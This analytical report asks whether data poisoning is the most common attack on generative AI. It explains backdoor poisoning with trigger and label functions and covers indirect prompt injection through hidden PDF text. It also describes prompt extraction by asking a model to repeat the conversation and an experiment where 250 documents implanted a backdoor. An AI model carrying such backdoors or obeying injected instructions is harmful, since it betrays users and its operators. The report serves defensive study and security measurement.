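# Is data poisoning the most common attack on generative AI systems?

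## What are data poisoning, prompt injection and extraction?

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code after learning patterns from large collections of examples. The most familiar are chatbots built on a large language model, a program that learns to continue text. Companies then adapt the model to answer questions or handle customers' requests. Attackers can interfere with these systems in several ways. In data poisoning, they corrupt the data a system learns from. In prompt injection, they give it text that overrides its owner's instructions. In extraction, they query it until they obtain something its owner meant to protect, such as private records or a working copy of its abilities.

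Some company surveys, and headlines about them, suggest that data poisoning is already widespread. Whether it is the most common attack matters mainly because security budgets are limited and the defences have little in common. A company defends against poisoning by tracing where its training data came from and checking that nobody has altered it on the way. It defends against prompt injection by limiting what the chatbot can see and do, on the assumption that somebody will eventually get it to misbehave, and against extraction by capping and monitoring queries. There is some sign that security teams use rankings to choose between these defences. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, counted more than 10,000 downloads in 48 hours for the new edition of its list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models.

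### Where each attack enters

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts them partly by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and partly by the access the attacker needs. For generative systems, it lists four kinds of access: control of some training data, control of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), control of outside material that the model will read, and the ability to send the model queries. Suppose, for example, that a home insurer wants a chatbot that answers policyholders' questions.

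The first stage, pre-training, happens at another company. A developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text, using material scraped from a wide range of internet sources. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which is more than any staff could read. An attacker needs to control only part of this text, and there are practical ways to do so. For instance, some training datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored copies of the pages, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If the poisoning works, it affects the model's parameters, so copies of the model carry the effect too.

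In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on data that is more carefully chosen and much smaller in volume than the pre-training data. It consists of example answers for the model to imitate and people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The developer may deliberately gather this data from many people, any of whom could be hostile. The insurer might then fine-tune the model again on its own records, such as five years of customer-service transcripts. Someone who could write into those transcripts would have a second place to plant poison, and the effect would last as long as the insurer used that version of the model.

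The insurer could also download a ready-made model that an attacker has put in a public repository. NIST calls this model poisoning, because the attacker controls the model itself and doesn't need to insert data into someone else's training run. Further training does not reliably remove malicious behaviour planted in a pre-trained model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such behaviour survived fine-tuning by later users, and other research in which it survived additional safety training.

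Retrieval happens after the model has been trained. When a policyholder asks about storm damage, the chatbot fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who controls one of those sources, perhaps a roofing firm's website or a PDF attached to a claim, can hide instructions in it. The attacker needs no access to training. The attack also doesn't change the model's parameters, so its direct effect ends, perhaps an hour or a year later, when the insurer removes the page or document from the chatbot's reach.

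Finally, anyone who can open the chat window can attack through ordinary use, by typing an instruction meant to override the insurer's own or asking questions designed to draw out hidden information. The attacker needs only query access. The effects of a typed injection normally end with the conversation, unless the chatbot has a memory or has already done something irreversible, such as sending an email. Extraction has lasting effects because the insurer can close the attacker's account but can't get back what the attacker has copied.

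Krantz and Jonker add in *What is data poisoning?*, an IBM explainer, that attackers can combine stages. For example, an insider might poison a training set and later type the prompt that triggers the planted behaviour. Most attacks are simpler, but an event may belong to more than one stage.

### The three attacks defined

NIST's glossary defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. Data poisoning is the kind in which the adversary "controls part of the training data". The adversary may aim to damage the model generally, change how it answers a few chosen questions, or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the adversary has picked.

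Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe backdoor attacks in mathematical notation. A training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output the model should learn to give. The attacker selects some of these pairs as the poison set, then alters their inputs with a trigger function T and their outputs with a label function L, so that (x, y) becomes (T(x), L(y)). In early attacks, T simply inserted the letters "cf" into a sentence. A model trained on both the poisoned and the unmodified pairs should behave normally on ordinary inputs and give the attacker's output when the trigger is present. T can also leave the input unchanged, in which case the planted behaviour appears on the kind of input the attacker selected, such as any question about a certain politician. Anyone who asks such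 a question then triggers the behaviour without knowing it.

Attackers try to keep a poisoned model behaving normally on ordinary inputs. Fendley and colleagues list this among the standard measures of a poisoning attack, along with its success rate, how much data the attacker has to alter, and how well the effect survives later training or defences (persistence). An insurer that tested its chatbot on a few hundred typical questions could easily miss a backdoor.

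Prompt injection depends on a weakness in how language models take input. An application's designer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt (such as "answer only questions about home insurance"), and the software joins them to the user's text and any retrieved material. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The attack is direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when the attacker plants text in material the model will read. The person harmed by indirect injection is often the user.

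A jailbreak, in NIST's terms, is a direct attack meant to get round restrictions on what the model will produce, such as talking the insurer's chatbot into writing malware. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap so heavily that published counts often combine them. Some definitions are broader still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes prompt injection as input from a malicious actor or a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Under that definition, an honest customer could commit a prompt injection by phrasing a question oddly. The rest of this report uses the narrower meaning, input that makes a finished model follow an attacker's instructions.

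Extraction covers several thefts that share a method, which is querying the model. Vassilev and colleagues separate them by what the attacker takes:

- In training-data extraction the attacker recovers text that the model memorised while learning. They report that for certain models researchers could get information such as email addresses at rates above 8 percent, although the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person.
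- In prompt extraction the target is the system prompt or other hidden text in the conversation. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 percent of prompts. One of those queries simply asked the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation.
- In model extraction the attacker learns about the architecture or parameters. Researchers have derived some internal dimensions, and one layer, of commercial models that they could reach only through queries.

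Extraction can also mean copying a model's abilities. A rival sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Engineers call this technique distillation and routinely use it to make a small model from a large one. It counts as extraction when the rival does it without permission.

An attack can fit more than one of these definitions, because prompt injection is defined by how the attacker's text takes effect and extraction by what the attacker obtains. For example, a typed command that overrides the insurer's instructions and makes the chatbot print its system prompt is both. Anyone who counts attacks using one label per event has to choose between the two, and two careful people could choose differently.

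### The narrow and the wide sense of data poisoning

So far, "data poisoning" has meant deliberately corrupting the data used to train a model, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or learning from human feedback. Many security writers also use the term for planting false or hostile content in the pages, documents or memories that a trained model reads.

Fendley and colleagues complain that the word "poisoning" is "underspecified" even among researchers, although the disagreement there is fairly narrow and concerns whether tampering with the training procedure counts as well as tampering with the data. They restrict the term to attacks on training and fine-tuning. Security companies use it more loosely. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Data Poisoning?* includes a passage on "knowledge poisoning" that covers both training data and the external sources an application consults. Vectra AI's *Data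 poisoning* describes poisoning as changing what a model "learns or retrieves".

OWASP's usage falls somewhere between. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the previous edition of its list, extends the term to embedding data, which is text converted into strings of numbers. Many retrieval systems store documents in this form for searching. In two of the entry's five example scenarios, the attacker uses prompt injection, so a reader would have trouble telling the two categories apart from the examples alone.

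The definition of data poisoning affects how attacks are counted. Suppose someone slips a false document into the insurer's retrieval library so that the chatbot misquotes a policy. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as indirect prompt injection. Under Vectra AI's wording, it would count as data poisoning. Below, "data poisoning" means the narrow sense unless labelled as wide.

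### Companies that rent their model

Many companies never train anything. They pay a supplier for access to a model through a programming interface, write a system prompt, connect some documents and open the chatbot to customers. If the insurer works this way, it has no training data of its own, and in the narrow sense nobody can poison what it does not have. (Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a rented model through the interface. A customer who does so has training data again, and the risk that goes with it.)

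The insurer can still rent a model that has already been poisoned. Generative AI relies on a small number of large models that support many applications, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a weakness in one of them can affect a wide range of the products built on it. A company that rents a model can do little to check it for poisoning, because few developers publish key details of their training data. Even an organisation that holds the parameters may be unable to find a hidden behaviour by inspecting them, although it could often audit open-source code that way.

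The insurer is still as exposed to prompt injection as anyone, because its chat window is open to the public and the chatbot reads outside documents. Attackers could also extract its system prompt and customer records, though any theft of the model's abilities is a loss to the supplier. So when a company that only rents its model reports data poisoning, the first question is what it means by the term. It may be using the wide sense, it may have learned of a problem at its supplier, or the survey question may have been vague.

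### What counts as an attack, and what counts as most common

People discussing AI security mix up vulnerabilities, demonstrations, attempts and incidents. The insurer's chatbot can illustrate all four. It treats text inside attachments as though it might contain instructions, which is a vulnerability whether or not anybody has used it. If a researcher builds a PDF with hidden commands and shows in a test that the chatbot obeys them, that is a demonstration. If a fraudster sends in a similar PDF with a real claim and the chatbot ignores the commands, that is an attempt, although it failed. If a second fraudster words the commands better and the live chatbot sends out another customer's policy details, that is an incident, meaning an attack or failure that has affected a system in real use.

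A taxonomy such as NIST's contains many demonstrations because its purpose is to set out what attackers can do. Its pages on indirect prompt injection repeatedly credit researchers with "proof-of-concept" methods. These demonstrations are useful to defenders but provide very little evidence of how often attacks occur. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs ATLAS, a public knowledge base of techniques used against AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new ATLAS filter that lets users tell emerging threats from mature ones.

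Poisoning is harder to fit into the four categories than prompt injection is. If the insurer's model contains a backdoor whose trigger nobody has ever typed, that probably counts as an incident, because the attack has already altered a system in real use. But the insurer would not have noticed anything to report.

"Most common" is also ambiguous. It could mean the attack that has affected the most organisations, caused the most incidents or been attempted most often, or the one that the most weaknesses would allow. The table gives invented figures for one year at 1,000 hypothetical companies, each with a chatbot.

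| Attack | Companies affected | Incidents | Attempts | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (narrow sense) | 400 | 2 | 30 | 200 |
| Direct prompt injection | 90 | 120 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 150 | 250 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Extraction | 60 | 700 | 90,000 | 900 |

A different type of attack ranks first in each column. Data poisoning affects the most companies because one attack hit a supplier whose model 400 of them use, though the counter recorded it as a single incident. Extraction has the most incidents because attackers repeatedly targeted the same 60 companies. Direct injection has by far the most attempts because a user can try it by typing one sentence, but nearly all of those attempts fail. Indirect injection has the most vulnerabilities because the counter treated every mailbox, document store and web connection as a separate one.

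The result also depends on how the counter divides the categories, even if nothing in the imagined world changes. If the two kinds of prompt injection are merged, the combined row has the most attempts and the most vulnerabilities. If the counter instead uses the wide sense of data poisoning and moves half of the 4,000 indirect-injection weaknesses into the poisoning row, poisoning leads the last column by 2,200 to 2,000.

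The first column comes closest to what security people mean by prevalence, which is the share of a defined group of systems or organisations that was attacked in a defined period. A prevalence figure needs both the group and the period. The rate of poisoning among companies that fine-tune their own models differs from the rate among all companies with a chatbot, most of which may be renting a model, and a percentage with no stated group could refer to either.

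Ranking attacks by danger doesn't show how common they are, because a rare attack can still be the one to worry about most. In the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, prompt injection comes first and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection took first place despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents.

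Real evidence matches the columns only roughly, and attacks can be recorded only if someone notices them. Scans of the public web can find attempts at indirect injection, incident databases list incidents that somebody disclosed, and security testers find vulnerabilities. Estimates of how many companies were affected usually come from surveys of companies.

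## Do surveys of companies show that data poisoning is the most common?

Several headlines about widespread data poisoning come from one survey, which is also the best evidence that data poisoning is the most common attack. In September 2025 IO (2025), formerly ISMS.online, announced that 26 percent of the UK and US organisations it surveyed had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Twenty percent reported a deepfake or cloning incident, in which a criminal imitates somebody's face or voice.

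Censuswide, a market research firm, surveyed 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers for IO between 23 July and 7 August 2025. Two thirds of them were in the UK. If they were a random sample of such managers, the margin of error on the 26 percent figure would be about 1.6 percentage points either way, so any large error would have to come from who answered or how they understood the question.

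IO's full account of the results, *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), gives the question as which types of security incident, if any, the business had experienced in the last 12 months. Of the businesses surveyed, 31 percent reported data breaches, 30 percent phishing, 29 percent malware infections and 27 percent cloud breaches, so data poisoning ranked no higher than fifth. It was well ahead of ransomware, which 19 percent reported. Taken literally, more of these businesses had their AI training data corrupted than had their files held to ransom, which is surprising, if only because a ransom demand makes ransomware hard to miss.

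These results are weak evidence about attacks on generative AI. Deepfakes use AI to fool people, and they target an employee or an identity check rather than a model. The attacks to compare with data poisoning are prompt injection and extraction, and neither is among the incident types that Muncaster reports. He doesn't print the full list of answer options, so respondents may have seen them. If Censuswide didn't offer prompt injection, poisoning may have ranked first among attacks on AI systems because it was the only one listed. A manager whose chatbot had misbehaved because of a customer's prompt might then have chosen "AI data poisoning" as the closest option.

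The claim also became slightly stronger as it was repeated. IO attributes the 26 percent to "surveyed organizations" in the body of its press release but omits "surveyed" from the headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* adds that people had thought such attacks "more theoretical than widespread". SC Media's *AI data poisoning prevalence examined* (2025) applies the figure to UK and US organisations generally and says it indicates a higher prevalence than anyone had thought.

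### Could attackers have poisoned a quarter of these companies?

IO uses the narrow sense of data poisoning. Its press release describes hackers corrupting the data used to train AI systems. Its chief product officer, Sam Peters, told TechInformed: "Instead of stealing and leaking data, the goal is to pollute it." A company can be attacked this way directly only if it trains or fine-tunes a model.

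Muncaster links the attacks to a trend for companies to build their own systems on large language models, but he doesn't say how many respondents had one. His closest figure is that 79 percent had adopted new technologies in the past year. The survey question asked about artificial intelligence, machine learning or blockchain "for security", so a firm could have answered yes because it had bought an email filter that uses machine learning.

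The meaning of IO's result depends on the missing figure, the share of companies that trained or fine-tuned a model. If half of the companies did, attackers must have poisoned 52 percent of that half to produce the result. If 30 percent did, the rate among them rises to 87 percent. If fewer than 26 percent did, the result is impossible unless some of the victims had not trained or fine-tuned a model.

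Other surveys point towards the lower end of that range. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), most organisations that had adopted generative AI used it through a supplier's programming interface, while hosting or fine-tuning a model remained "a niche". Among organisations in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) that had suffered an AI security incident, only 26 percent said they had trained the AI in-house. Another 26 percent said it was open source, and the rest had bought it from a vendor. Neither survey covered a cross-section of businesses, and IO's respondents may have been unusual. But IO's sample included firms with fewer than 50 employees, and few of those were likely to be training language models.

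The figure could still be right if, for example, attackers poisoned a model that many of the companies rent. But about 780 managers would then have had to find out about the poisoning, when even the supplier might not have known.

The other possibility is that respondents had different kinds of AI in mind. Companies have trained fraud detectors and spam filters on their own data for years, and IO's release mentions that poisoned models can undermine fraud detection. A manager whose fraud detector had been poisoned would be right to answer yes. But the 26 percent would then cover more than generative AI, and IO's published results don't show how much of it involves generative AI.

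### How would a manager know?

Suppose the home insurer's security manager receives the questionnaire. In March the chatbot began quoting last year's prices because a colleague had uploaded an old document. In May the company's fraud-software supplier sent a vague notice about "data integrity". In June a tester showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the chatbot swear. The manager has no evidence either way about whether anybody tampered with training data.

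She could tick the box for any of these reasons. The old document put false content in front of the model, but by accident. The tester's trick demonstrated prompt injection, and the supplier's notice might have meant anything. She could also wrongly leave the box empty if the model contains a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

According to Muncaster, 86 percent of IO's respondents felt prepared to detect data poisoning, defend against it and recover from it. But IBM found that only 30 percent of organisations that had suffered a breach involving an AI model reported robust validation of their training data. The rest probably wouldn't have noticed a few hundred altered records.

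### How false alarms could produce 26 percent

Epidemiologists have a standard way to work out what wrong answers do to a survey. It uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of poisoned companies that say they were poisoned. Specificity is the share of unpoisoned companies that say they were not. Then:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first product gives the correct yes answers, and the second gives the false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that data poisoning has hit 2 percent of 1,000 companies, or 20. If sensitivity is 80 percent, 16 of those 20 say yes. If specificity is 75 percent, a quarter of the other 980, or 245, say yes by mistake. In total, 261 companies say yes, or about 26 percent.

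In this imaginary survey, 94 percent of the companies that reported data poisoning were mistaken, even though three quarters of the unpoisoned companies answered correctly. This is because poisoning is rare in the example. There are 49 unpoisoned companies for each poisoned one, so the quarter that answered wrongly far outnumber the companies that were poisoned.

Nobody has measured either rate for IO's question, so the example shows only what is possible. It does not refute the survey. Rearranging the formula gives the true share for any pair of error rates:

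true share = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With sensitivity still at 80 percent, an observed 26 percent implies a true share of about 10 percent if specificity is 80 percent, and about 32 percent if specificity is 99 percent. The survey's figure could therefore be too low. If poisoned companies usually fail to notice, with sensitivity at only 40 percent and specificity at 95 percent, the true share would be 60 percent. Difficulty in detecting poisoning is therefore a reason to raise the estimate rather than dismiss the survey's figure.

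A false-alarm rate of 25 percent might be believable, given another of IO's results. Muncaster reports that 71 percent of respondents' organisations had received a fine in the past 12 months for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules. In IBM's 2025 study, where all the organisations had suffered a breach, 32 percent of breaches led to a fine. If 32 percent of the organisations in IO's survey had also been fined, and all of them said so, then 57 percent of those without a fine must have claimed one.

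This is a loose check. The two samples cover different countries, and the fines question may have confused people in ways that the incidents question didn't. But the changes since the previous year are strange too. The share of organisations reporting no fine went from 0 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025. Reports of authentication breaches went from 2 percent to 20, and the share naming a sprawl of IT systems as a challenge went from 1 percent to 35. A new questionnaire or a different mix of respondents seems a likelier explanation than such an eventful year. (The 2024 survey was much smaller, for one thing, and Muncaster notes that it also covered Australia.)

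Wrong answers can change how attacks rank in a survey, as well as how common each one appears. Suppose that attackers poisoned 2 percent of companies and hit 10 percent with a more recognisable attack, and that 80 percent of victims notice in each case. If 25 percent of the companies that were not poisoned wrongly report poisoning, and 5 percent of those that escaped the other attack wrongly report that one, about 26 percent of all companies will report poisoning and 12.5 percent the other attack, making the rarer attack appear about twice as common. Errors like these could have put data poisoning above ransomware, since few managers would be unsure whether they had received a ransom demand.

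Researchers would probably learn more from follow-up calls to 50 of the managers who said yes than from another 3,000 questionnaires. They would need to ask which model the attacker targeted, what data the attacker changed, and how the company found out.

### Surveys that asked about attacks through the prompt

Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia/Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa between March and May 2025. In the previous 12 months, 32 percent of their organisations had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt, and 29 percent had experienced an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications. The text of Gartner's announcement includes no figure for data poisoning.

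The gap between Gartner's 32 percent for prompt injection and IO's 26 percent for data poisoning is very weak evidence that prompt injection is more common. The margin of error for a random sample of Gartner's size would be about 5 points, nearly as large as the gap. The bigger problem is that the two surveys gave very different results even when they asked about the same kind of event. Gartner found that 62 percent of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack, while IO found 20 percent a few months later. That difference is much larger than the 6 points between prompt injection and data poisoning.

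Some of the deepfake gap probably comes from wording. Gartner asked about attacks, and a manager who received a fake voice message and deleted it could fairly count it as one. IO asked about incidents, which sounds more serious. It is also unclear whether the 32 percent figure for prompt attacks includes failed attempts. If it does, it is surprisingly low, because anyone with a public chatbot can expect customers to try to make it misbehave. If it counts only successful attacks, it is rather high.

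There's no good reason to compare the raw percentages from the Gartner and IO surveys, or to use deepfake reports as a common yardstick. In Gartner's survey, about half as many organisations reported a prompt attack as reported a deepfake. In IO's, a third more reported data poisoning than reported a deepfake. Measured against deepfakes, poisoning is well ahead of prompt attacks, which reverses the ranking by raw percentages.

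Lakera's survey is more relevant because it covered only generative AI. Between June and August 2025, Lakera collected 183 valid responses from people who work on AI or its security. Fifteen percent reported a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, up from about 9 percent in 2024. These incidents most often involved prompt injection, data leakage or biased output. Data poisoning is not on that list, as one would expect given that hardly any of the organisations fine-tuned a model.

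But 15 percent of 183 is about 27 people. Lakera recruited respondents partly through its professional network and partly by inviting players of Gandalf, its prompt-injection game in which people try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. These players are more likely than most people to recognise prompt injection in their workplace. Lakera warns that its respondents may lean towards security-conscious people and early adopters, and it calls the results directional rather than statistically representative.

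Lakera's incident rate is also a share of all the organisations surveyed, although only 45 percent of them were implementing generative AI and the rest were exploring or planning it. If all the incidents happened at organisations that were implementing it, the rate among them was about a third. IO's figure has the same weakness.

### Surveys that put both attacks on one list

A fair comparison requires asking the same people about both attacks in the same survey. IBM's 2025 report comes closest to this. IBM and the Ponemon Institute studied organisations that had suffered a data breach, and 13 percent of them reported a security incident on an AI model or application that had resulted in a breach. Those organisations then identified the type of incident, and could choose more than one.

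Data poisoning came last with 15 percent. Supply-chain compromise led with 30 percent, followed by model inversion (24 percent), model evasion (21 percent) and prompt injection (17 percent). In model inversion, an attacker works out sensitive training data from a model's answers.

These percentages describe very few companies. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* gives a total sample of 600 organisations, so the 13 percent with an AI breach were about 78. Prompt injection affected about 13 companies and data poisoning about 12. The order would have flipped if one respondent had answered data poisoning instead of prompt injection. Even model inversion, a form of extraction, affected only about seven more companies than data poisoning.

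IBM's categories also overlap. IBM describes evasion as manipulating a model's inputs to make it misbehave, which for a chatbot is very close to prompt injection. If all the evasion cases were prompt injection, the combined share would be between 21 and 38 percent, depending on how many companies ticked both. The poisoning figure could also be too low, because a company that downloaded a poisoned model might well have ticked "supply chain", which IBM describes as including compromised apps, plug-ins and programming interfaces.

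The choice of companies probably also makes poisoning look less common than it is. The study covers companies that suffered a data breach, which usually means that somebody saw or stole information. Extraction does that by definition, but an attacker who poisons a model may never take anything, so a company that suffered only poisoning might not appear in the sample.

With those cautions, IBM's figures can be compared with IO's. Fifteen percent of 13 percent is about 2 percent, so about one in fifty of IBM's breached organisations reported data poisoning, compared with one in four of IO's respondents. (The invented example above also used 2 percent, by coincidence.) IBM counted only AI incidents that resulted in a breach, which explains some of the difference, but the gap is so large that this may not explain all of it.

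The share of breached organisations reporting an AI-related breach has since risen from 13 to 21 percent, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary. The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations, so about 126 should have reported such a breach. However, the published summaries rank attack types by cost, which doesn't show how common each type is. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), inversion is the most expensive, at an average of 6.07 million dollars, followed by prompt injection at 5.89 million. Baker Donelson also places data poisoning among the costliest.

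According to IBM's article, many of the AI-related breaches in the 2026 study came from compromised programming interfaces, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud systems. The 2025 ranking was similar, with supply-chain compromise first. Ordinary break-ins may therefore be the most common attacks on companies' AI systems, with prompt injection, extraction and data poisoning all less common.

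Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026) reports far higher numbers. The IT services company polled 201 senior cybersecurity leaders in the US. Ninety-three percent reported experiencing prompt injection and 92 percent "context poisoning", which usually means planting false or hostile content in the material a finished model reads. Cognizant names data poisoning as a third threat with a high incident rate, but the text gives no percentage for it.

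Cognizant also reports that 83 percent of the organisations had experienced an AI-related security incident in the past 24 months, which is hard to reconcile with 93 percent having experienced prompt injection. Perhaps Cognizant asked about prompt injection only at organisations that had had an incident, in which case about 77 percent of the whole sample had experienced it. Or perhaps respondents counted blocked attempts as experiencing prompt injection but not as incidents.

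Cognizant reports a below-average incident rate of 71 percent for organisations with complete visibility of their AI systems, and credits their good security. It reports an above-average rate of 93 percent for organisations where a chief information security officer runs the security function, and credits their good detection. Either explanation could be true, but if a low rate can mean good security and a high rate can mean good detection, it is difficult to tell from these rates who was attacked most.

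The poll's result depends on how data poisoning is defined. If the term excludes context poisoning, prompt injection has the highest percentage that Cognizant gives. Context poisoning alone is only one percentage point behind prompt injection, or about two of the 201 respondents. A definition that includes it would also count any companies that reported data poisoning but not context poisoning, which could make data poisoning the most common attack in the poll.

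The table sets the surveys side by side. "Not given" means that the sponsor's published text has no figure.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figures count | Data poisoning | Prompt attacks | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO | 3,001 security managers, UK and US, July to August 2025 | Types of security incident in the past 12 months | 26% | Not given | Compliance software |
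| Gartner | 302 security leaders in several regions, March to May 2025 | Attacks experienced in the past 12 months | Not given | 32% | Research and advice |
| Lakera | 183 people working on AI or its security, June to August 2025 | Generative AI security incidents in the past year | Not given | Among the most frequent types in the 15% that had an incident | Protection against prompt attacks |
| IBM (2025 edition) | 600 organisations, about 78 of them with an AI breach | Types of AI incident, among those 78 | 15% | 17% | Security software and services |
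| Cognizant | 201 senior security leaders, US, 2026 | AI threats experienced | Not given (context poisoning 92%) | 93% | AI security services |

### What the sponsors sell

All five sponsors make money when companies worry about security, which gives them a reason to favor high numbers. A general tendency to exaggerate wouldn't affect the ranking, because it would raise the numbers for every attack together. A sponsor's interest in one particular attack could affect the ranking, and the sponsors differ in this respect.

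IO sells help with standards such as ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems. Its chief executive, Chris Newton-Smith, recommended adopting such frameworks in the press release that announced the 26 percent figure. The poisoning result fits that recommendation well, because defending against poisoning largely means keeping good records. Lakera sells software that screens what goes into and comes out of a model. Its survey found that prompt injection was among the most frequent incidents, and its report recommends that kind of screening.

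This doesn't mean that either company invented anything. Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which result to put in the headline, and they naturally ask about the problem they know best. Thales, which sells encryption and other data protection, fits this pattern. Biometric Update's *Thales warns AI ecosystems could become new insider threat without stronger governance* (2026) reports that 61 percent of respondents to the company's 2026 survey said attackers had targeted their AI applications, mainly to get at sensitive data. Someone who read only that survey might conclude that data theft was the main problem.

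In May 2026, Cognizant launched a set of security services for companies that use AI agents, and its announcement warned of "manipulated models, poisoned prompts and corrupted agent behavior" (Cognizant, 2026). Because Cognizant sells protection against all of these, it has no need for any one of them to rank first. The phrase "poisoned prompts" mixes the terms for data poisoning and prompt injection, which survey respondents have to tell apart. IBM and Gartner also have little at stake in the ranking, so IBM's near-tie deserves more weight than its small sample alone would justify.

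### Worry is a different question

Many security surveys measure what people fear rather than what has happened to them, and the two kinds of percentage are easy to confuse. Darktrace's *THE State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 92 percent of security leaders are concerned about the security implications of AI agents in their workforce. That figure doesn't measure how many of those agents have been attacked. Darktrace sells AI-based defences, and 96 percent of the leaders also agreed that defensive AI significantly improves their security.

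IO's report covers both the attacks that companies had suffered and those they feared. In the foreword, Newton-Smith places data poisoning high on the list of emerging concerns. But Muncaster gives no figure for it when listing what respondents feared in the coming 12 months, which was AI-generated misinformation (42 percent), AI-generated phishing (38 percent) and employees' unauthorised use of AI tools (34 percent). If a quarter of these organisations really had suffered a poisoning attack in the past year, one would expect more of them to be worried about another.

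Lakera's respondents also worried about different problems from the ones they had experienced. Asked to pick the top risks from a list, 46 percent chose data privacy, 34 percent unauthorised access and 29 percent novel vulnerabilities. Prompt injection appeared by name only in the incident question. Concern can also change quickly. Privacy stood at 73 percent in the 2024 survey, and Lakera attributes the fall to companies now handling privacy as routine compliance work.

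In Cognizant's poll, the attacks that more leaders had experienced tended to be a top concern for fewer of them. Prompt injection had been experienced by 93 percent of the leaders, by their own report, but only 38 percent named it as a top concern. For context poisoning, the figures were 92 and 26 percent. Cognizant considers this a dangerous gap in attention, but most of what the leaders had experienced may have been harmless, and they may have been right to worry more about phishing.

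## How easily can a generative model be poisoned in experiments?

Researchers who poison a model themselves know exactly what they put in, unlike managers answering a survey, so they can measure how much poisoned data an attacker needs. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison a model, and the largest models tested needed no more than the smallest.

The experiment was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to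 use computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. To separate the effects of model size and data volume, the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

The poison planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. To check whether this had worked, the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict:

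perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i based on the tokens before it. If every token were as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options, the perplexity would be 50. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250 documents.

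### Why a fixed number mattered

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be safer than small ones, because attackers would have to supply more text to make up the same percentage of a larger dataset. Anthropic argues in its post about the study that such percentages would require an amount of poisoned content that would probably never exist.

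The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The table shows this percentage for each model size, alongside the number of documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1 percent.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
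| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The attack on the largest model therefore needed about one six-hundredth of the material that the older assumption implied. Souly and colleagues mention as a possible reason that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

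The pattern also held in smaller experiments. The researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Adding more clean transcripts to the home insurer's fine-tuning data may therefore not dilute a poisoned batch.

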